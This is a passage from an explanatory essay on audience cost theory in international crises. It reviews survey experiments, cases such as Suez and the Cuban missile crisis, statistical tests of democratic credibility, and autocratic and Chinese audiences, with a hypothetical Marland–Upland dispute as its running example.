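| Country A's government | Fall in the share expecting the people to approve | Rise in the share expecting an attack |
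|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 27.1 points | 21.8 points |
| Dictatorship | 30.0 points | 23.7 points |

The first column is good evidence that people in a target country can foresee that voters in the threatening country would punish a leader who backs down. The second column is weaker evidence that this foresight makes them believe the threat, because it compares a country that threatens with one that says nothing. A threat may make an attack seem more likely for reasons unrelated to voters. Takei and colleagues raise the possibility that public threats work through a country's reputation abroad.

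Comparing public threats with private ones is a better test, because voters can't punish a leader for abandoning a threat they didn't know about. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, an earlier experiment by Takei with 1,203 American citizens, found that both kinds persuaded observers that a country would stand firm. Public threats were more persuasive, but the effects were small. Audience costs may therefore account for only a modest part of the rise of 22 to 24 points.

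The fall in expected approval also combines two costs that Kertzer and Brutger separated, disapproval of the threat itself and disapproval of backing down. Takei and colleagues say this doesn't matter for their question, which is whether the target foresees any punishment at all. But it matters for tying hands, because if Americans thought that Country A's people would mainly resent the threat itself, they would have no reason to think that retreating had become harder. The experiment had no version in which the leader carried out his threat, so it can't show whether respondents expected him to win more approval at home by attacking than by backing down.

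Respondents may also have assumed that foreigners think as they do. Nomikos and Sambanis found that Americans disapprove of foreign leaders who back down, and respondents could easily attribute the same opinion to people in an imaginary country. A real foreign public might be more forgiving or might never hear of the threat.

### Citizens and officials

The respondents were ordinary citizens, but in a crisis officials decide whether to give way. Takei and colleagues defend surveying citizens on the grounds that experiments on officials are usually too small to detect modest effects, that officials and citizens have given similar answers in related research, and that public opinion influences what officials want.

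The second argument rests partly on an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and with the public. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected how resolved a country seemed to each group. Quek, by contrast, found that targets were no more likely to give way to a threatener who had sunk costs. One reason for the difference may be that Quek's players had to act on their judgment and bear the result, whereas the Israeli politicians only had to assess a country's resolve.

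The politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the same signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences, but their military or political experience did not. In the island game, by contrast, every target draws the same conclusion from the same vow. A vow by Marland's prime minister that would convince one president of Upland may not convince the next, even if her voters and the penalty stay the same. She therefore needs some idea of who will hear the vow before she can choose the right penalty.

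The target also considers evidence other than the signal. In 2021 the same three political scientists described American citizens as "intuitive deterrence theorists," who judge a country's resolve by its military strength, stake in the dispute, past behavior and costly signals. The results largely held for the Israeli politicians too. On this account, Upland would consider the prime minister's vow along with Marland's dependence on port fees and what Marland did in the last dispute.

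A threat may stand out more in an experiment than it would between old rivals, because the experiment's unnamed country has no past. In a 2014 book, Yarhi-Milo found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. Khrushchev, for instance, seems to have given little thought to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, although Kennedy had announced the blockade on television.

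The historical record may make targets look less perceptive than they are. If a target sees that a threatener would be punished heavily for retreating, it has reason to settle before a crisis begins, so the crises that do occur will tend to be ones in which the target expected little punishment. Takei and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why historians find so few targets that took audience costs seriously, and why Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any evidence of such costs in crises since 1945.

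### Three ways to make retreat cheaper

Besides giving way or resisting, a target that understands the threatener's politics can try to make retreat less politically damaging for her. Xenophon left his enemies a way out when he attacked, and a target can do the same for a leader whose public vow makes it hard to back down.

Retreating would cost the unresolved prime minister $250 million and closing the port would cost her $200 million, so she will close it unless Upland can bring her political loss from retreating below $200 million. If it does, she will back down and Upland will have its dam. This won't work on a resolved prime minister, who would close the port even if her voters forgave her completely.

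**Counterthreat.** Upland could announce that if the port closes it will stop buying Marland's fertilizer, which would cost Marland another $100 million. Closing the port would then cost the unresolved prime minister $300 million, so she would retreat even if her voters were as angry as before. They might also be less angry, because she could say that closing the port had become more expensive since she made the threat. New information made respondents much more forgiving in the experiment by Levy and colleagues.

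A counterthreat can also make retreat look like submission. If Marland's newspapers presented retreat that way and the political loss rose to $350 million, the prime minister would close the port after all. Upland's president would have staked his reputation too, and both leaders might be committed to incompatible positions, like Schelling's two bargainers with their letters.

Upland could reassure Marland by promising to release a minimum flow of water in dry months and to build no second dam. Marland's farmers would then lose less if their prime minister backed down, and she could tell them that her vow had won something. This would work only if Upland meant the promise and Marland's voters believed it.

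*Price of Peace* (2020), a study of the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program, reports that costly signals of reassurance mostly changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so opinion became more divided. In Marland these people would probably be the doves, who mind a leader's inconsistency less than hawks do. Upland's promise would therefore probably do least to calm the hawks, whose anger makes it hardest for the prime minister to back down.

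Upland could use normative framing to try to change the standard by which voters judge a retreat. It might take the dispute to an international court, or argue that no country should close a port that carries food. A prime minister who backed down could then say that she had respected the law or spared civilians. Otherwise she would seem to have lost her nerve. Evers and colleagues found that voters do listen to such reasons.

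The target can easily frame a retreat as wise, but the words come from an adversary. If Upland's president praised the prime minister's wisdom, her opponents would quote him at rallies. A mediator or a court could make the same argument with less damage to her.

### When a target would want to do this

Upland gains most from helping the prime minister back down when it thinks she is unresolved but locked in, since she would then carry out the threat only because of her vow. It gains less when it is going to give way anyway, because then nobody tests the vow. Before she speaks in public, Upland would do better to negotiate quietly, so that there is no vow to soften. Afterward, she may infer from open efforts to help her back down how much Upland fears a closure, and hold out for more.

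Upland must also compete with people in Marland who want the penalty to stay high. An opposition party that hopes to win the next election will call Upland's promises a trick and its court case a delaying tactic. The prime minister may also have made a vow that is hard to soften. If she promised to close the port "unless our farmers are protected", she can accept a guaranteed flow without breaking her word, but she can't if she promised to close it on the day the dam's gates shut.

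### What a movable penalty does to the models

In both the island game and Fearon's model of a long crisis, the target can't change the threatener's audience costs. Suppose instead that every target in the island game routinely makes retreat easier, because the threatener might be locked in. The penalty for retreating then ends up at 0.2, however bold the vow.

Threateners who foresee this will treat a penalty of 0.53 as if it were 0.2 from the start. The outcome is then the same as with a ceiling of 0.2, where some unresolved threateners bluff and the risk of war is 0.40 instead of 0.30. Targets themselves do slightly worse, with an average payoff of about 0.70 instead of 0.72. They take the island from bluffers who back down, but they can no longer reliably recognize resolved threateners, so they end up in more wars. If targets could reduce the penalty only by a fixed amount, threateners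 could compensate with bolder vows, as long as their voters cared enough to support a larger penalty.

The dispute over the mining valley gives the target a stronger reason to interfere. Marland had the upper hand in that dispute because its audience costs rose faster. Suppose Upland could slow the rise in Marland's costs from 10 points a week to 5, the same rate as its own, perhaps by reassuring Marland's public from the beginning, and both leaders knew this.

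| Out of 100 crises | Marland's cost rises by 10 a week | Marland's cost rises by 5 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Upland backs down | 62 | 35 |
| Marland backs down | 16 | 35 |
| War | 22 | 30 |
| Time after which neither side backs down | Week 10 | Week 16 |

Upland wins the valley without a war more than twice as often. If its president would never back down, Marland now gives way 45% of the time instead of 33%. An unresolved president still expects to gain nothing on average. The crises last longer, and more of them end in war because the two sides are now evenly matched and neither gives way on the first day.

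Fearon's conclusion that leaders would want strong domestic audiences therefore depends partly on what their rivals can do about those audiences. Upland can do much less to make retreat easier when the threat is a law that automatically closes the port than when it is a speech, because Upland would have to get the law repealed, and a parliament that has adjourned can't repeal it.

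## Whether audience costs shaped real crises

Survey respondents who read about a broken threat think less of the leader who made it, and people in a target country can foresee this reaction. Neither finding shows that audience costs ever decided a real crisis between governments. Showing this would require evidence from minutes, letters, polls and memoirs.

Evidence that audience costs shaped a crisis might show that a leader chose public words because they would be hard to take back, that she privately feared punishment for retreating, or that the target gave way because it noticed she was bound. Each piece of evidence has a rival explanation. She may have gone public only to rally her own side, her voters may have been angry about what the country lost and cared little about the broken word, and the target may have given way because her army was stronger.

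According to Snyder and Borghard, a crisis would prove that audience costs were at work if voters opposed using force before the threat, then punished the leader for not using it. Since these voters never wanted the war, only the empty threat could explain their anger. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case, but the test is hard to pass because the most dovish survey respondents punished inconsistency only mildly, and the polls of the 1950s could easily have missed so small an effect.

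### Crises since 1945

Snyder and Borghard took a standard catalogue of international crises and rated how clear the threat was in each one involving the United States. They surveyed other democracies' crises less formally. They then studied four crises in which audience costs seemed most likely to have worked, because the threat was unusually clear or because people at home were arguing about national honor. They reasoned that if the effect was absent in these cases, it was unlikely to matter much elsewhere. They found little evidence of audience costs and gave four reasons why.

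Leaders rarely make threats that would bind them. A 1977 study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no twentieth-century crisis in which a leader used a threat to create a commitment she did not already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than explicit ones, and leaders who did issue a clear ultimatum almost always meant to fight anyway. Leaders also learn during a crisis how much the other side will risk, and one who has already bound herself can't act on what she learns.

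Vague threats also make it easier for leaders to excuse backing down. A leader can say that the opponent's action was not the kind she warned about, or that a boycott fulfilled the threat. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all.

Snyder and Borghard argue that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader kept her word. Voters also care about national honor, but a foreign challenge can damage it even if the leader has said nothing.

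The last reason is that the target may pay little attention to public opinion in the country threatening it. Psychologists find that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its conduct by its character rather than by the pressures on it. A government that thinks this way about Marland will focus on whether the Marlanders are stubborn rather than on the prime minister's voters. Even when a target looks at public opinion, it may see a reason to doubt the threat. In 1994, when President Clinton threatened to invade Haiti, only 31% of Americans supported the intervention. Haitian opponents chanted the name of Mogadishu, the Somali capital, to remind him that he had pulled out of Somalia after light casualties. Haiti's leaders still gave in, so something other than American voters must have persuaded them.

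The United States took part in 54 of the crises, more than twice as many as any other democracy. This may bias the results, because a very powerful country can often make its threats believable without tying its hands. Snyder and Borghard answer that the Soviet Union was a formidable opponent in several of these crises and that many others involved weaker democracies.

### Two threats that leaders dropped

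The Suez crisis of 1956 is a rare case in which democratic leaders issued an ultimatum and then retreated. Egypt had taken over the Suez Canal from its British and French owners. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt as a pretext for seizing the canal themselves. They then gave both sides twelve hours to withdraw from the canal and told Egypt to admit British and French troops. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped on November 6 after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

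| When | What pollsters asked the British public about | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops | 34% | 49% |
| November 1–2 | Taking military action in Egypt | 37% | 44% |
| December | Having taken military action | 49% | 36% |
| December | Having accepted the cease-fire | 53% | 34% |

A few days after the cease-fire, 53% agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Labour attacked him for using force and for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. Fifteen Conservatives abstained in a vote of confidence, but they had wanted a harder line from the beginning. Eden resigned in January 1957 for health reasons, though some hawks in his party may have encouraged him to go, and the Conservatives won a larger majority in 1959. In France, Prime Minister Guy Mollet stayed in office and his approval rose.

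Snyder and Borghard see Suez as particularly clear evidence against audience costs. It is good evidence that voters forgive a leader for abandoning a policy they never liked, but American pressure gave Eden a better excuse than most leaders have. The ultimatum is also a poor test of whether such threats persuade a target, since Britain and France hoped to use it as a pretext and had little wish for Egypt to comply. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did pay attention to British politics. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, film of a huge antiwar rally in London led Nasser to cancel a plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. He saw that the British public would let Eden retreat.

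Jimmy Carter lost support at home during the Iran hostage crisis. In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. At first 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By March 1980, 60% wanted stronger action. On April 17 Carter said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action." A week later the US had to abandon a rescue mission, and Carter never attacked. By June, 74% rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the presidential election.

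Snyder and Borghard think the public punished Carter for weakness and incompetence. Americans had turned hawkish before he made the threat, and in December 1980, 56% still said he should have given Iran an ultimatum right after the seizure. A search of American newspapers found no direct complaint that his actions failed to match his threats. But pollsters never asked about this, and a hawk who wanted Iran bombed would have been angry with Carter whether or not he had threatened it. We can't tell from the record how much extra punishment the threat brought him, if any.

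Early in the Iran hostage crisis, Carter warned of grave consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and sent an aircraft carrier. Gary Sick, who worked for his National Security Council, believed that Iran's leaders took this seriously. Carter's threat in April 1980, which was meant to get the hostages released, failed. He faced the same voters both times, so the difference probably lies in what he demanded.

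### Great-power crises from 1875 to 1962

Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who teaches political science, published a similar study in 2012. *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of university course notes, lists his twelve cases, which run from a war scare in 1875 to the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958–62. Each case involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and ended without war. He mainly tested whether the opposing government had taken the democratic leaders' audience costs into account.

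According to Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders do not create audience costs on purpose and that their opponents ignore such costs when they do arise. He also argues that other factors explain the outcomes better, including military preparations, reports from spies and the behavior of third countries.

Scholars interpret the Fashoda crisis of 1898 differently. French forces had moved into the upper Nile valley, which Britain regarded as its own. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising correspondence with France, and Schultz quotes observers who thought this had locked the government in. Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury probably hoped the facts would calm an overexcited public and protect his freedom to negotiate. Instead, politicians made such fierce speeches that even minor concessions became impossible. Snyder and Borghard add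 that the public was furious as soon as it learned of the French advance, and that hard-liners in the cabinet were already pressing Salisbury. Salisbury may well have ended up bound, but he probably did not mean to be. Slantchev and Trachtenberg agree that British military moves, rather than the publication, made France yield.

Germany came closer to using audience costs deliberately in 1911, when it challenged France over Morocco. Its foreign minister, Kiderlen, stirred up opinion at home to strengthen his position in the negotiations. His threats inflamed nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat. Slantchev points out that the theory assumes this kind of backlash, and that it happened in a state that was not a full democracy. The episode supports the idea that audiences punish retreat, but it doesn't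 show that the tactic works, since Germany gave way.

Slantchev also objects that Trachtenberg provides little evidence for his central claim, that opponents ignored audience costs. In 1878 Britain threatened war with Russia over the terms Russia had imposed on the Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg considers public statements unimportant in this crisis because Russia never doubted that the British prime minister, Disraeli, would fight if the terms were unsatisfactory. Slantchev replies that Russia still had to learn which terms would satisfy Disraeli. Slantchev also argues that several of Trachtenberg's cases can't test the theory. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, for instance, neither side wanted to risk war, so neither had much reason to threaten it.

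### Does a leader who inflames the public count?

India's border dispute with China exposes a disagreement about what audience costs are. The Indian public first learned of the dispute in September 1959, when the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, began publishing his correspondence with China. He refused to compromise and later sent troops forward into the disputed mountains, where China attacked and defeated them in October 1962. Nehru is said to have told a colleague that if he gave up the territory, he would no longer be prime minister.

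Slantchev thinks the theory's mechanism was at work. In his account, the opposition forced Nehru to publish, the public outcry made concessions impossible, and China concluded that India had committed itself to making none. Snyder and Borghard reply that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win, so they weren't concerned about whether Nehru kept his word. They also think he favored a hard line throughout and, as the founder of independent India and the leader of its dominant party, had little to fear from voters.

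For Snyder and Borghard, an audience cost is only the punishment for failing to carry out a threat. Slantchev would also count the punishment a leader faces because her own campaign has made the public more belligerent. Both definitions fit the model of growing costs equally well, because in both cases the leader's own actions increase the punishment for backing down. The broader one is harder to test, since a historian must show that the public would have been less belligerent if the leader had kept quiet. That is plausible in India's case, because at first only the government knew of the dispute. But publication could have tied Nehru's hands only if he would otherwise have compromised, and Snyder and Borghard's evidence suggests that he would not have.

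Trachtenberg later chose cases differently, by looking for historians who had no interest in the theory but had described leaders as trapped by their own words. *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) applied this approach to two presidents who had publicly promised to defend South Vietnam. Trachtenberg concluded that Kennedy did not consider himself locked in. Bronwyn Lewis found that Nixon wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's collapse. The four scholars who commented were mostly persuaded, but Richard Betts was only half convinced, because a president may plan to leave without victory and still be unwilling to accept defeat. The evidence is weaker for Kennedy than for Nixon, because Kennedy died before he had to choose.

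### The Cuban missile crisis, link by link

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy demanded on television that the Soviet Union remove them, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did. On the surface, this is what the theory predicts. The five links set out at the beginning, from a public threat to a target that gives way, let us check the steps in between.

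**The threat was public but vague.** On September 4, after a Republican senator publicized rumors of Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles there, but he did not say what he would do. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said the administration issued the warning to satisfy critics at home and did not expect the Soviet Union to do anything so crazy. On October 22 Kennedy announced a naval blockade as a first step, again without saying what would follow. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had pointed out privately that the administration had promised only to act, so a blockade and close surveillance might be enough to keep its word.

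The public would probably have punished Kennedy for inaction. Before the missiles came to light, 70% of Americans already wanted tougher measures against Cuba, short of war. The treasury secretary warned in a note that letting the missiles stay could give the Republicans a majority in the House. Inaction would have hurt Kennedy even if he had never issued a warning, so most of the punishment he faced was not an audience cost.

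**Kennedy expected to be punished if he did nothing about the missiles.** The day after his television address, his brother Robert, the attorney general, told him he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed. On October 16 he had said he regretted his September warning, because doing nothing after ruling the missiles out would increase the risks. This is the best evidence in the case that his own words had made retreat harder. But by "risks" he may have meant the Soviet Union's reaction, not the voters'. The Kennedys also saw political danger in being too aggressive. Robert thought an ordinary American might consider a Soviet offer to trade missiles reasonable and wonder why the president was bombing Cuba instead.

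**Khrushchev paid little attention to Kennedy's position at home.** At their earlier summit in Vienna, Kennedy had said that his narrow election victory left him unable to make big concessions. Khrushchev replied that American prestige would not suffer if the United States left Berlin. He expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections, when they would be ready to fire. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him that the missiles would cause "a political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead anyway.

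Slantchev accuses Trachtenberg of inconsistency. Trachtenberg discounts Gromyko's warning because Khrushchev ignored it, but for 1878 he relies on the Russian ambassador in London, who was also only an adviser. This criticism weakens the 1878 case more than the Cuban one, because there is direct evidence that Khrushchev ignored the advice. Gromyko also gave his warning well before September 4, at a time when Kennedy had made no clear threat, so he was predicting anger about the missiles rather than about a broken promise.

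Khrushchev backed down in the Cuban missile crisis, but Snyder and Borghard find no sign that Kennedy's audience costs influenced him. He had other reasons. American forces were on high alert, he had reports that an invasion might be near, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy worried that Gromyko might announce the missiles before President Kennedy's address, which would publicly commit the Soviet Union to keeping them, so he suggested speaking first. He evidently believed that public statements can bind even a government without elections. This concern shaped American tactics, although the Kennedys did not try to bind themselves in the same way.

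### What missing evidence is worth

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of these doubts about the theory but do not think case studies can confirm them. Trachtenberg, and Snyder and Borghard, rely heavily on finding no document in which a leader plans to bind herself. Gartzke and Lupu argue that leaders would seldom write such a plan down, because a public that learned of it would be less willing to punish them for backing down. Politicians may also sense, without ever putting it into words, that a public promise will be hard to break.

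This explains much of the silence about leaders' intentions. It works less well for 1962, because the Kennedys were recorded talking bluntly in private about impeachment and public opinion. Since they were so frank about their political fears, they had little reason to hide a plan to exploit them. It also does little to explain the silence on the Soviet side. A Soviet official who believed that voters had tied Kennedy's hands would have had good reason to tell Khrushchev, since it was an argument for caution. Silence about the target's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence against the theory than silence about the threatener's, although authoritarian archives are far from complete.

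Gartzke and Lupu also object to the choice of easy cases. In their view, failing to find audience costs in the crises that seemed most favorable shows only that they are no more likely to matter in those crises than in others, not that leaders can't use them. The logic is correct, but it leaves the theory in a weak position, because if a clear ultimatum, an aroused public and a worried leader don't make audience costs easier to find, it is hard to say where to look for them.

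Another defense rests on the selection problem, which implies that leaders never incur the strongest audience costs. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders must run some risk of punishment for the mechanism to work, and that some leaders are caught making empty threats.

How well this defense works depends on the version of the theory. In the island game with an unlimited penalty, no threatener breaks a vow, so the game predicts a lack of punished leaders. But resolved threateners still make clear vows that keep targets away, so the record should contain many binding threats, and Snyder and Diesing found none. In the mining-valley example, about 45 crises in 100 end with a leader who retreats after the penalty has begun to grow. If real crises resembled that example, punished leaders would be common, but Snyder and Borghard say that supporters of the theory have not offered a single example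 from a democracy.

The only version of the theory that avoids both objections is that targets settle before any crisis begins. Crisis histories can neither support nor refute this version. Gartzke and Lupu concede that the difficulty of testing the theory counts against it, but argue that it doesn't justify accepting a flawed refutation.

Slantchev draws the opposite lesson from the shortage of clear threats. He argues that leaders who use vague language and private channels to keep their freedom must believe that abandoning a clear public threat would hurt them. This is a good argument that leaders fear audience costs, but they might also avoid an ultimatum because it would provoke the target or because they want to learn more before deciding. Even if Slantchev is right about the motive, leaders who avoid audience costs don't gain the credibility that those costs are supposed to provide.

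Gartzke and Lupu prefer to test whether voters know enough about a crisis to hold a leader to her words, because this premise does leave evidence. Most people follow foreign policy only loosely, and they depend on news media that may not report a threat clearly or mention it again later.

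## Democracies, autocracies and the strength of their threats

Audience costs might show up as a pattern across hundreds of crises even if historians can't find them in a single one. Fearon conjectured that these costs rise faster in democracies. If he was right, and voters can remove a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can, targets should believe threats from elected governments more readily and give in to them more often.

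### What an opposition party reveals

Schultz offered another reason to expect this pattern, one that doesn't require voters to care about a broken promise. In a democracy, opposition parties also talk publicly about a crisis. They want to win the next election and have a fair idea of whether the country would support a fight. If Marland's voters would welcome a closure of the port, the opposition would lose votes by resisting it, but if voters would hate it, the opposition has good reason to say so, and Upland will hear.

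Suppose, with invented figures, that Upland thinks the prime minister is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. The opposition supports 90% of threats by resolved prime ministers and 30% of threats by unresolved ones. If the opposition supports this threat, Upland should raise its estimate of the chance that she is resolved to 75%. If the opposition dissents, Upland should lower its estimate to 12.5%. In the island game, support would raise the share of deterred targets from 11% to 22%, and dissent would cut it to 2%. An unresolved prime minister who expects dissent has less to gain from a bluff, so she is more likely to keep quiet.

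Slantchev (2004) modeled citizens who learn about a policy's quality from politicians, who may mislead them for advantage, or from news media, which may be inaccurate or biased. In his model, politicians' statements can create audience costs only in regimes between democracy and autocracy, and only under restrictive conditions. This suggests that a free press may matter more to audience costs than party competition does, but it doesn't refute Schultz, in whose model the opposition party informs the target rather than the voters.

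### What the dispute records showed

In 1999, Schultz tested two competing theories about threats made by democracies. The older theory predicts that targets will doubt these threats and resist more often, because elected leaders can lose office over a costly war. The other predicts that targets will resist less often, because democracies reveal their intentions more clearly and so their threats are more believable.

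Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, used records of military disputes between 1816 and 1980 to measure whether the target responded with military action. Targets were less likely to do so when the state that started the dispute was a democracy. The difference was as large as that between facing a minor power and facing a major one. Using a partial test, Schultz tentatively ruled out the explanation that democracies choose targets that are unlikely to respond.

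Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, compared dispute outcomes with states' political institutions and also found strong support for Fearon's model. But they found that relative military strength affected who won, whereas Fearon had argued that known strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun. In 2001 Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf studied crises from 1918 to 1994 and credited audience costs with helping democracies prevail. Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart found that crises between two democracies go through fewer stages of escalation, as Fearon expected. Schultz points out that this may also be because democracies think it wrong to threaten each other.

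If elections make threats more credible, that effect should vary with the electoral calendar. *Presidents on the cycle* examined 66 international crises between 1937 and 2006 and found that American presidents tied their hands more often when an election was near. This fits the theory, but a president who wanted to look tough to voters would do the same, even if it didn't make his threats more convincing to foreign governments.

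### What counts as a threat

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the evidence that democracies make more credible threats in a 2012 article, *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*. They argued that the standard records of military disputes contain few threats of any kind, and few successful democratic ones. The records include incidents in which nobody demands anything, such as the seizure of a foreign fishing boat. If Marland's navy seized an Upland barge and Upland only sent a letter of protest, a researcher using Schultz's measure would count Upland as a target that did not resist, even though Marland made no threat and Upland gave nothing up.

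Records of who won a crisis have a different flaw, because a state can win by fighting rather than by threatening. Downes and Sechser therefore used Sechser's list of explicit demands backed by a threat of force between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful only if the target complied. By this measure, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

This is a better measure of what the theory is about, but the list leaves out threats that leaders decided not to make. In their lecture slides *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes & Informational Effects of Audience Costs*, Kurizaki and Whang (2014) therefore class the study among those that ignore the selection problem. If targets tend to settle early with democracies, the list would miss a real democratic advantage. That possibility doesn't restore the earlier findings, because Schultz and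 the others also studied disputes that had already begun, and their measures of success were worse.

Moon and Souva (2016), in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, raise a different objection to the tests. They argue that audience costs can help when a target doesn't know how resolved the threatener is, but not when the two sides are fighting because neither can trust the other to keep a settlement. This can happen when one side is growing stronger and will soon be able to demand more. A test that mixes both kinds of conflict could miss an effect that exists in only one.

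Suzuki (2018), in *Audience costs, domestic economy and coercive diplomacy*, used Moon and Souva's work to test a new prediction, that threats should be more credible when the economy is doing badly, because a leader in trouble at home can least risk a foreign failure. Suzuki found no support for it. FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists this as a failed replication of Moon and Souva's *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, and records no other attempt. The label is misleading, because Suzuki's finding counts against the idea that audience costs depend on the economy but has little bearing on Moon and Souva's own result.

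### Audiences without elections

The early studies also lumped all autocracies together. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that grouping them this way had created the apparent democratic advantage. Most dictators depend on a small group of officials or officers who can remove them, and these insiders can serve as an audience as voters do.

Insiders who want to remove a leader have to coordinate, because a plotter who acts alone will fail. Weeks compares this to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose each of two ministers would gain 4 points if they removed the leader together and 2 by doing nothing. If a failed attempt leaves a minister with nothing, she will join if she is more than 50% sure that the other will. If the leader controls the secret police and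 she would lose 6 points by failing, she has to be more than 80% sure. She also can't safely ask the other minister whether he would join. And if she owes her job to the leader and would lose it if he fell, removing him may be worth less to her than doing nothing, in which case she will never join.

The Soviet Union shows both situations. Stalin controlled the secret police and could arrest officials at will. Khrushchev had no police force of his own, and the officials who removed him in 1964 first got the KGB, the security service, to cooperate. Nearly all of them kept their posts afterward. In Argentina, members of the military junta removed three leaders between 1976 and 1983.

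Foreign governments must also be able to see that insiders could punish the leader. Weeks expected this to be hard in new democracies and unstable autocracies, where outsiders can't tell who has the power to remove whom.

| Kind of government | Why its threats should or shouldn't be credible | Did established democracies have an advantage over it? |
|---|---|---|
| One-party rule | Party bodies, rather than the leader alone, control the police and appointments | No |
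| Military rule | Officers owe their rank to the military hierarchy | No |
| Personalist rule and some monarchies | The leader can keep insiders from organizing | Yes |
| New democracies and unstable autocracies | Outsiders can't see whether the leader would be punished | Yes |

Weeks's results match these expectations, but she measured success much as Schultz had, by whether the target responded militarily. Downes and Sechser's criticism therefore applies to her evidence as well as to the evidence she was attacking. Her examples also show that insiders can remove a leader, but not that they would do so because he had backed down from a threat. Americans, at least, seem to assume that backing down would hurt an autocrat at home, since respondents in the experiment by Takei and colleagues expected about the same disapproval for a dictator as for an elected leader.

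### China's public

Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, but they may still disapprove of an empty threat. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) gave Tomz's invasion scenario to 3,261 Chinese adults in two surveys in 2014, with China in place of the United States. Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher when the government had threatened the invader and then done nothing than when it had stayed out from the start.

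The rise was 5.6 points in the first survey and 14 in the second. Only about 200 people read each version in the first survey, so its smaller rise could easily be due to chance. The second survey was larger but used a different answer scale. Respondents came from an online panel and were younger, more urban and better educated than the population. They do not seem to have been afraid to criticize, since about 41% disapproved of what the government had done.

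In a third survey about a promise to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission, respondents said they disapproved of breaking the commitment mainly because it would damage China's reputation abroad. Many were willing to complain on social media, through government offices that deal with the public, or to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Li and Chen suspect that leaders take such complaints seriously because online anger can turn into protest. They cite research showing that Chinese censors tolerate harsh criticism of leaders but not posts that could lead to street protests.

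The wording of a threat matters too. In 2019, the political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two experiments on China's territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they liked bluster, meaning tough, vague talk that led to nothing. They also approved more of restraint when the government presented it as preparation for later success. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested justifications for restraint in an imagined dispute over islands that both China and Japan claim, and found that leaders could use them to reduce disapproval. A Chinese leader can therefore please the public with vague threats without being bound to act, so a foreign government has little reason to treat a vague warning from Beijing as a commitment.

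Weiss had earlier studied a stronger tool, street protest. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government let crowds demonstrate against the United States. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it kept demonstrators off the streets. Weiss argued that both decisions were signals. A protest against a foreign country can turn against the government, especially if the government makes concessions, so allowing one makes it more dangerous to back down. By preventing protests, the government keeps a compromise possible and shows the other side that it wants one.

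An elected government usually can't choose whether to have an audience in this way, but having the choice also weakens the signal. If the police could send the crowds home at any time, the protests would not tie the government's hands, and a foreign ministry might dismiss them as staged. The protests are convincing only to the extent that the government has lost some control over them, and that loss of control also makes them risky to allow.

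### Working backward from what states did

We can't tell from disapproval in a survey how large a loss leaders expect. Structural estimation tries to measure that loss by reversing the ordinary use of game theory, which is to predict what players will do from their payoffs. It starts with what states did and looks for the payoffs that would best explain it.

1. The researcher writes down a game. In Kurizaki and Whang's, one state may challenge another, the target gives way or resists, and a challenger that meets resistance fights or backs down.
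2. Each payoff depends on things the researcher can observe, such as military strength and how democratic the state is, plus a random part that stands for everything else.
3. For any guess about the payoffs, a computer solves the game and calculates how likely each outcome is for each pair of states.
4. The computer adjusts the guess until the outcomes in the historical record are as likely as possible.
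5. The audience cost is the difference between the challenger's estimated payoff from backing down and its payoff from never having made a challenge.

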